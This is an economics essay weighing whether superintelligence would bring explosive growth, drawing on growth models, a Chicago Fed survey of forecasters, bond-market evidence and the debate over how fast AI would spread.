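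Energy and materials must limit growth eventually. AI won't create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist says. But these limits would keep growth near normal only if they were close to what we use now, and for energy at least, they aren't. The Earth receives several thousand times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would become a thousand times larger in about 26 years, so physical limits could end explosive growth within a lifetime, but it's much harder to see why they would prevent it from starting.

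In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) lists other things already in fixed supply, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded roads and flight paths, some aspects of government, and the human touch. He gives about a one in three chance that something of this kind permanently limits GDP growth before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Ten times today's rate would be about 30 per cent a year, so growth could still be far above normal even in this outcome.

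The importance of construction time depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Trammell imagines a fully automated economy in which each robot produces A robots' worth of output a year. If people invest a fraction s of output in new robots, and a fraction d of the robots wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of sA − d. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so A is 0.4. Investment is 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. With these numbers, Trammell's formula gives growth of 3 per cent, about the world's current rate.

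One argument for normal growth is that taking people out of production doesn't by itself make machines build more machines faster. This is a better argument than a vague appeal to bottlenecks. Growth might even start below 3 per cent, because the economy would also have to pay for the robots that replaced the workers.

But growth would be unlikely to stay at 3 per cent. Today, a single improvement in technology makes everyone richer once, whereas in a fully automated economy it would raise the growth rate permanently. If A, the productivity of machine-building, doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, growth would rise to 11 per cent. If A stayed at 0.4 but the owners invested half of output instead of a fifth, growth would be 15 per cent. Growth would stay at 3 per cent only if the owners kept investing at today's rate and the superintelligence could not double A. Trammell thinks the physical limit on A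 is enormous, since an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year without a supply chain.

Regulation can hold back an economy for as long as it stays in force, as Yudkowsky argued about vaccines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's advisers met to discuss the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency must give fifteen days' public notice of such meetings.

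Trammell thinks internationally coordinated regulation, along with slow adoption, could plausibly delay rapid growth by two or three decades. He doesn't expect the delay to last, because once robots do every job better than people, some jurisdiction will probably let them take those jobs. An economy growing by 15 per cent a year doubles in five years. A neighbour growing that fast would overtake countries that chose to stay slow, so the rules would have to cover almost the whole world.

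If anything keeps growth near normal, it is probably demand for services from other people, because improving a robot doesn't make it human. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was always available. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch.

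Restrepo is probably right about the doctor, and less obviously right about the therapist. People may value a wedding guest or a chess opponent mostly for being human. But such services would keep growth near normal only if people spent nearly all of their extra income on them. Even then, robots could multiply the output of everything else, so most of the physical world would have changed.

### Models in which AI can do everything

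Restrepo's model assumes that every kind of work, including science and physical labour, needs only a finite amount of computing power, and that total computing power keeps growing without limit. Output can't grow indefinitely without more of what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order. The rest is supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality, design, judging court cases and, he suggests, academic economics.

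In this model the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. If it left one bottleneck to people, output of everything else would keep growing while the bottleneck's output stayed the same. Some computing power would then be more valuable at the bottleneck than where it was already being used. Once every bottleneck is automated, output grows as fast as computing power does. People may keep much of the supplementary work permanently, so a fair part of the labour market could look familiar even in an economy far larger than ours.

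Restrepo says that superintelligence needn't cause explosive growth, because output grows ever faster only if computing power does. Growth could still be far above normal. By his figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 per cent a year, and output growing at that rate would double in less than three years. If AI also does the science, output grows faster than computing power, by a margin that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

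In practice growth might be slower than this, since physical work also needs energy and machinery, and neither has ever grown as fast as computing. Restrepo's conclusion also follows largely from his assumptions that a finite amount of computing power can do any job and that computing power is unlimited in the long run. If both are true, no essential job can remain a bottleneck forever. Still, anyone who expects normal growth to continue indefinitely after superintelligence arrives should be able to say which assumption is wrong.

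Other models do allow explosive growth. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) separate two effects. When AI substitutes for workers, capital can in effect replicate itself, which typically speeds up growth. When AI also produces knowledge, capital can improve itself, which speeds up growth further. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI is likely to do both. Jones and Tonetti count a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among several that raise the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. More output funds more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again. Growth explodes if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

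Jones and Tonetti include the same feedback in their own model, so they don't rule out an explosion either. They first estimate that the United States would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic".

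They then run the model forward with three possible endings: machines take over every task, people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, mostly because the model leaves out physical limits. If people keep 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls towards half a per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

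The most prominent economists who argue that bottlenecks will hold back growth agree that growth could explode if no bottlenecks remained. In slides for a talk on the subject, Jones sums up his view as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" The disagreement is largely about how soon the last bottlenecks will disappear.

### Modest growth from modest AI

Jones and Tonetti also run a slower version of the model, the one critics usually quote. In this version, machines improve relative to people by 3.6 per cent a year, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without acceleration. An earlier draft, from January 2026, put that gain at 19 per cent, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change again.

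At 3.6 per cent a year, machines become about three times as productive relative to people over thirty years. Even at the computer industry's 9.5 per cent, the gain is only about fifteenfold. These projections reasonably extend the history of automation, but they don't describe the arrival of superintelligence. The slower one is a forecast of modest gains from limited AI, so it isn't evidence that superintelligence would have little effect on growth.

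Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Timing also matters. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, about three times the rate in their faster version.

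Jones and Tonetti's model is also closer to explosive growth than its slow version suggests. Whether growth explodes as the human share shrinks towards zero depends on how strongly ideas, automation and income feed on one another. Growth explodes if their measure of this feedback is above 1. They get 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for business as a whole, so a small change in their assumptions would make growth explode even in the slow version. If the measure stays at 0.95 and population grows by 1 per cent a year, their formula gives eventual growth of about 19 per cent a year, though not within this century.

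Acemoglu's low estimate, which Jones and Tonetti report as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, is another forecast about limited AI. It's easy to get a number of this size. As a hypothetical example, if AI takes over 5 per cent of all tasks and makes them 15 per cent cheaper, total costs fall by 0.75 per cent, or less than 0.1 per cent a year for ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 points a year.

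Acemoglu's estimate assumes that AI affects a small share of tasks. A forecast about superintelligence would have to assume that it affects nearly all of them, and we can't infer from his result what would happen then.

### What GDP can miss

Growth forecasts are usually forecasts of real GDP, and its growth might stay near normal even while the world changes completely. Statisticians calculate GDP growth roughly by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose factories double their output every year, while services provided by humans grow by 1 per cent. If people spend half their money on factory goods, GDP grows by about 50 per cent a year. But factory goods keep getting cheaper and people want only a limited amount of them, so their share of spending falls. When they make up 5 per cent of spending, GDP grows by about 6 per cent a year. When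 they make up 1 per cent, it grows by about 2 per cent, even though factory output still doubles every year.

Trammell argues that GDP growth could stay low even after AI has automated everything, because AI would invent new goods. He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1 per cent a year. People still get just as much food, and now they have music as well. But they gradually shift their spending to the music, so GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent. GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented string quartets, even though everyone is better off.

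The supply of old stories has, in effect, already exploded, since anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like. This doesn't show up in measured growth because people now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In Trammell's model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited in this way, but measured growth never changes because by then people always have something newer to buy.

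GDP could also grow explosively while people became worse off. This could happen if a preference for services provided by humans were holding growth down and a government banned human labour.

Trammell thinks that under full automation, robots building robots would naturally push growth up by a factor of a million or more. But he is so unsure how people would spend their money in such a world that his middle range for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He also allows for growth slower than today's, though he doesn't claim that flat GDP is the most likely result. Once he includes the chance that something in fixed supply limits growth, he sees about a 50% chance that measured growth never exceeds ten times its current rate.

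Near-normal growth with superintelligence would be a problem for Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which depends on when world output doubles. Kokotajlo doubted that GDP would give much warning before people lost control of AI. If Trammell is right, GDP may also be a poor measure of how much has changed afterwards.

A forecast of 3 per cent growth after superintelligence could therefore describe two very different worlds. In one, robots are everywhere, most familiar goods are nearly free and people spend their money on things that don't exist yet. The other looks much like ours. Trammell suggests watching energy consumption to see how fast we are using up physical resources, and this measure would also help tell the two worlds apart. A robot population that doubles every year needs roughly twice as much power every year, unless the robots become more efficient just as quickly.

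## What forecasters expect when told to assume rapid AI progress

Most economists who predict modest growth also assume modest AI progress, so their forecasts don't show what they think very capable AI would do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The median economist in their survey expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. When asked to assume that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the same group forecast 3.5 per cent.

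### Who answered and what they had to assume

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with a record of very accurate predictions. Most results combine the two AI groups as "AI experts".

Answering the questions took eight hours on average. Experts were paid $100 an hour to take part, but only about 3 per cent of those invited finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two of them came from a list of well-known economists such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but the results changed little.

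Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then made new ones under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

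The paper summarises the rapid scenario as one where "AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks". In this scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal, customer service agent and clerical worker. It writes books good enough for a 2025 Pulitzer Prize and negotiates the contract. Robots can assist in any home or factory in the world.

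Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not its adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business could delay its use. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economics blog Money and Banking calls this a demanding standard and suggests keeping it in mind when reading the 14 per cent chance that economists gave the rapid scenario. If AI ever meets that standard, the economic effects should also be larger, because cost and reliability are two of the main things that keep firms from using a new technology.

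The rapid scenario still falls short of superintelligence. "Most" tasks leaves room for exceptions, and some of the examples are modest, such as a robot that assists in a factory, where people presumably still work. But an AI that does years of research in days is already far beyond any human researcher. The scenario is probably closest to strong AGI, except that strong AGI does virtually everything, and more cheaply than people.

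The scenario describes AI in 2030, but the later forecasts are for 2050, so they depend heavily on how much each respondent assumed AI would improve in between. If it kept improving at anything like its earlier pace, the economy of 2050 would probably include superintelligence, and might have included it for a decade or more. A respondent who assumed very little improvement after 2030 was forecasting an economy with much weaker AI.

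### The forecasts

The table gives the median forecast for each group. "Overall" is the forecast respondents gave before assuming any scenario. The last two columns are for 2050 under the rapid scenario.

| Group | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, rapid | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, rapid | Labour-force participation | Wealth share of richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
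| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

An extra percentage point of annual growth adds up over time. At 2.5 per cent a year, output after 25 years is 1.9 times today's, and at 3.5 per cent it is 2.4 times. In the paper's projection, where growth in the rapid scenario starts at 3.3 per cent, output in 2050 is 25 per cent higher than in the overall forecast. The American economy has grown by about that much since 2016. Growth in the rapid scenario is still far below the explosive growth that some economists think possible.

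The forecasts for work and wealth change more visibly. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62 per cent in early 2026. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2 per cent by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mostly because the population is ageing. Under the rapid scenario they expect it to fall to 55 per cent, and the extra drop is equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. Unemployment rises only to 6 per cent, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The richest tenth of households, who owned 71 per cent of national wealth in 2023, would own 80 per cent, their highest share since the late 1930s. Median household income rises by about a quarter, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000, while output more than doubles.

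Karger and colleagues point out that all these changes have historical parallels. For example, American growth averaged about 4 per cent a year from 1951 to 1973, and labour force participation was below 60 per cent before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Respondents also gave a low forecast, with a one in ten chance that the true figure would be lower, and a high forecast, with a one in ten chance that it would be higher. For growth in 2045–49 under the rapid scenario, the economists' median low and high forecasts were 1 and 7 per cent, and the AI experts' were 2.3 and 9.3 per cent. The paper's pooled distribution of all the economists' forecasts gives about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. In that case, tens of millions of people would have left the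 labour force, which has no parallel in modern American history.

Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 per cent. The pooled distributions count any growth above 10 per cent as 10 per cent, so they don't distinguish a strong boom from explosive growth.

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 per cent chance, yet their overall growth forecast for 2025–29 was an ordinary 2.5 per cent. These figures are consistent. Their median forecasts were 2.0 per cent under slow progress, 2.6 under moderate and 3.3 under rapid, and weighting these by the average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent gives 2.5 per cent. Explaining the modest overall forecast therefore requires explaining why economists expected only modest growth even under rapid progress.

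### What the forecasters disagree about

Two people who disagree about AI and the economy may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what it will do to the economy once it has improved. An analysis by Cunningham in 2025 concluded that the disagreement is mostly about the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2045–49, the shares are:

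- 75.3 per cent from each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario
- 19.4 per cent from forecasters disagreeing with one another about growth within the same scenario
- 5.0 per cent from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- 0.3 per cent from forecasters disagreeing with one another about which scenario will happen.

The economists are mainly unsure. Where they disagree, nearly all of the disagreement is about what AI would do to growth. The pattern is even stronger for labour-force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40 per cent of the variance and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.2 per cent.

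Two respondents may picture different AI systems when they read the same scenario, so a disagreement about AI can look like one about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this weakness but think its effect is small, because the respondents' written explanations suggest that most of them read the scenarios in a similar way. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

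A more basic reason the pace of AI seems to matter so little is that the median economist thinks rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth in 2025–29. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. With an effect of one point, moving from 6.7 to 20 per cent changes the overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. For someone who thinks the rapid scenario means growth of 30 per cent, the same move changes the forecast by 3.7 points.

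Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore seems unimportant partly because the respondents expect the pace to have so little effect on the economy. In February 2026, members of a separate expert panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. The decomposition is good evidence about how these economists disagree with one another, but much weaker evidence about the wider argument between economists and people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may have missed the most extreme views.

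### Whether the answers fit the scenario

The reason economists gave most often for their modest growth forecasts was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Under the rapid scenario, some worried that growth would suffer if huge numbers of people left work, or if AI led to unrest or an existential catastrophe.

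These reasons easily justify the forecast of 3.3 per cent for 2025–29, which if anything looks too high. The period ends at the start of 2030, but the rapid scenario gives AI until the end of 2030 to reach the capabilities it describes, so AI might reach them only after the period is over.

These explanations are much less convincing for 2045–49, when firms would have had about fifteen years to start using the AI. Under the rapid scenario, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 62 per cent of all work hours by 2050, so they don't seem to think firms would ignore it. An ageing population also matters less if machines can do most of the work that retired people used to do. The economists expect AI to use 15 per cent of American electricity in 2050, compared with about 1 per cent in 2024. The figure covers only servers, not robots, but it still doesn't look like a forecast of an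 economy running as many artificial workers as it can power.

A better defence starts from the survey's definition of capability. If AI costs as much as a person, a firm saves nothing by replacing its staff, and the economy gains only from having more workers. A respondent who assumed that AI would stay that expensive could reasonably forecast a modest boom. But the cost of running a given AI has recently been falling about tenfold a year, so AI that matched human costs in 2030 would probably be far cheaper long before 2045. The economists could still be right if some essential task remained a bottleneck, or if people invested too little in new machines. A bottleneck is harder to believe in the rapid scenario, which includes robots that can help in any factory.

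Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents may have relied too much on historical data. The survey displayed past figures prominently next to each question.

Some of the employment forecasts look like continuations of the past. Under the rapid scenario, the economists expected information, finance and professional services to employ about 20 per cent of the labour force in 2050, almost exactly the share they employ now. This is strange, because in that scenario AI will have been better than every paralegal and clerical worker for twenty years. The figure counts everyone who works in these industries, including cleaners at banks, but that still covers most of the country's lawyers, accountants and programmers. Superforecasters expected the share to fall to 16 per cent. Economists also ranked occupations by how much they expected employment to grow by 2030, and the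 ranking barely changed when they assumed rapid progress. That is weaker evidence, because each person saw only ten of the 43 occupation groups and 2030 is very soon.

The respondents did expect some departure from the past. Under the rapid scenario, economists expect total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 1 per cent now. Because the population is growing more slowly than it did after the Second World War, output per person could rise faster than it did in the postwar boom. It's also sensible to give a lot of weight to 150 years of steady growth through one great invention after another, but people had to operate all of those inventions, and the machines in the rapid scenario mostly don't need people to operate them.

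The forecasts for the 2040s seem to fit a world in which AI is an excellent assistant that firms adopt gradually and robots fall short of expectations. Many people find that world likely, and some respondents evidently had it in mind when they assumed slower progress in robotics. But it involves less progress than the scenario the survey described. The survey is therefore good evidence that economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI, but only weak evidence that growth would be modest.

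The same habit may affect policy. Of six proposals, the economists most favoured retraining displaced workers, which 72 per cent supported, while only 14 per cent supported a job guarantee. They gave these opinions without assuming any scenario. When they considered rapid progress, several noted that AI might advance faster than people could retrain.

### What interest rates can tell us

Karger and colleagues offered prizes for well-argued explanations, but it will be a long time before anyone can check a forecast for 2050. Investors who buy a thirty-year bond have their own money at stake, so bond prices might be a better guide to what people really expect.

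Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that beliefs about advanced AI should show up in long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Lenders then have to offer borrowers less money or charge more for it, and rates rise in both cases. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is:

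r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, a common choice, an extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by two points. An extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one point.

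In January 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

A third possibility is that investors expect very capable AI but think it will change little. Suppose that, like the Chicago economists, they see a 14 per cent chance that AI adds one point to growth. By the formula, this would raise interest rates by less than 0.3 points, too little to notice among the other things that move them.

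Even a belief in explosive growth may be hard to detect from bond yields. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that, before a thirty-year bond pays out, AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that the money hardly matters. They would pay about 10 per cent less for the bond, which would raise its yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. If they thought the chance was 50 per cent, the yield would rise by about 2.3 points. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't think such an outcome is likely within thirty years, but investors could still take the possibility seriously.

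The theory also depends on what growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. If AI mostly gives people new goods, as in Trammell's string quartet example, an extra dollar may still be very useful in a rich future because there will be more to buy. People would then keep saving, and interest rates need not rise.

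Interest rates could also rise largely independently of growth, if households compete for wealth before AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition, in which a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated labour it will control. In the model, the competition alone raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it.

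### How bonds react to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at changes in interest rates rather than their level. They measured how yields on US government bonds moved in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If each release makes investors expect more growth or more danger, yields should rise.

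Bond yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the predicted date moved earlier, and showed no clear change around the other 13.

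The result is fairly solid for such a small sample. Its direction stays the same when the paper drops any three releases, or controls for economic surprises and stock-market volatility. But more than half of the releases came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. Across all 30 releases, the fall is statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side, but not over a window of 30 days once the paper corrects for testing many bonds at once. The share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the laboratories, showed no lasting reaction to the same releases.

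Taken literally, the standard theory implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points, to produce the fall. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have dropped by 1.5 points, or the yearly risk by 2.9 points. It's hard to believe that investors watched three years of rapid AI progress and concluded that growth would be so much slower or extreme outcomes so much less likely.

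Catastrophe and abundance can't fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would both be worthless if everyone died, so a change in the chance of extinction shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. That ratio did change for bonds of about nine years and longer, which suggests that investors also revised their expectations about futures in which money still matters.

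Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI may go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less and therefore save more. Rich households may also save most of their new wealth and put some of it into government debt. In either case, yields could fall even while investors expected AI to make the economy grow faster. Faster growth may also make it easier for the government to repay its debt, although the price of insurance against an American default didn't fall as this would suggest. We can't determine from their data which explanation is right.

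The choice of models may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates closed models from open ones, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, so the overall effect of AI news may be smaller than the closed releases suggest. But Andrews and Farboodi still got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

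Investors seem to think AI matters for more than the profits of technology companies. But a new chatbot is mostly evidence about the next few years of AI, and a bond yield combines investors' views on how likely superintelligence is, when it might arrive and what it would do. An investor who expects superintelligence in 2035 followed by ordinary growth would pay about the same for a thirty-year bond as one who expects no superintelligence.

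## How fast superintelligence would spread through the economy

The economists in the Chicago survey most often cited slow adoption as the reason for their modest forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known version of this argument. They expect AI to transform the economy, but only over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI far more advanced than today's, but not superintelligence, which it calls incoherent as usually conceived. Others use its argument about slow adoption to explain why even a superintelligence would change the world slowly. Whether the argument applies to superintelligence depends on what causes the delays.

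### Four stages of delay

Narayanan and Kapoor think a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post that the two of them reviewed in draft, describes four:

- Invention is the discovery of a new method, such as a better way to train a language model.
- Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor.
- Adoption happens when people and firms start using the product.
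- Diffusion, in a narrower sense than usual, is the change in organisations, laws and norms that adoption requires.

In the slides for the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists what slows each stage. Researchers concentrate on the same popular ideas. A model that can do a task may still not do it reliably enough to sell. People need time to learn and trust new tools, and then firms have to reorganise and legislatures change the law.

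The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. But Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about twenty years to develop, because each version had to be safe enough for the road before it could collect the data for the next one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to be more like driving, which AI has to practice in the real world, than like chess, which it can learn by playing against itself. Language models have already learned from the internet, but much of the knowledge firms use is secret or has never been written down. AI will have to learn it by doing the work, which it can do only where people allow it.

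If this is right, nobody can build a superintelligence in private and release it into an unchanged world, because the world would first have to adopt a long series of weaker systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore offers weak support for the view that superintelligence will arrive soon and change little.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors drove only about 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories, and didn't pass half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the technology became available.

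The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That change required new buildings, cheap power from utilities, and engineers and managers who knew how to design such a factory. Owners whose old buildings were still serviceable had little reason to replace them quickly.

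### The reply from the *AI 2027* camp

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, three of which directly concern speed.

Their first disagreement is about which users determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project thinks these examples show only how the most cautious institutions behave, and that the boldest users set the pace. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, connect it to its systems and train the staff, whereas doctors started using ChatGPT themselves, often without asking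 anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) disputes figures that suggest AI is already widely used. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. A company can now deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but most of them will keep working as they did before.

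Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the average doctor, but the argument about bold users doesn't depend on the average. Suppose firms run mostly by AI have 5 per cent of a market of fixed size, and their sales grow by 50 per cent a year. They will have more than half the market after six years, even if no other firm changes anything. This can happen only if new firms can enter the market and customers can switch, so a cautious hospital won't lose patients to a bold one that has no licence.

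The AI Futures Project also focuses less on hospitals than on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI, and want it for their own research. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so it could spread quickly even if their account is correct.

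The reply also covers learning from experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so any limit on how fast something can learn to drive must allow at least that pace. Self-driving cars took decades because they need far more data than a teenager does, and the AI Futures Project sees no reason to assume that AI will always be so inefficient. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But strong AGI by definition learns at least as well as top humans, so anyone who assumes it exists can't also assume that it needs twenty years of road tests.

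The third dispute is about whether AI can greatly exceed people. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual in allowing this, and that in tasks such as forecasting elections, trained people with simple tools are already close to the best anyone could do. The AI Futures Project answers that the best human performance keeps rising as methods improve, so there's no reason to think it has just reached its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they count tools as part of human ability, so better AI will make people better forecasters too. This dispute may matter less for the economy than either side suggests, because millions of copies of a merely excellent engineer would be enough to change most industries.

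Human supervision could slow the spread of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by supervising it, and they predict that supervision will become a growing part of human work. If people have to check all of AI's work, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work themselves, output can rise to only about ten times its present level. Firms would then have a strong incentive to check less. The AI Futures Project doubts that supervision would keep working once AI is much cleverer than its supervisors.

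### Delays that strong AGI would remove

Much of the cost of adopting a new technology is skilled labour. Somebody has to find out what it is good for, redesign the work, connect it to old systems, train the staff and fix what breaks. During electrification, people who could do this were scarce. Strong AGI would supply this labour itself because, unlike any earlier technology, it could do the engineering, training and management.

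Firms also have a lot of practice at absorbing new workers. American employers hire about five million people a month. If they could take on AI workers at that rate, they would have one for every employed American in less than three years. The comparison isn't exact, since most of these hires replace someone who left, and the employer already knows what the job is. But it suggests that an AI that could do a whole job might spread as fast as firms hire people, which is much faster than factories bought motors.

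Other delays have little to do with a lack of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. Engineers know how to build something better, but institutions haven't managed to replace the old system. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fairly quick, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. In law, if both sides have an AI that writes excellent briefs, they may just submit more briefs.

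The AI Futures Project suggests that laboratories could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. This is possible, but the project doesn't explain it enough. A superintelligence could draft a better rule overnight, and perhaps work out how to compensate everyone who would lose from it, but it could do as much for a group that wanted to keep the old rule. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

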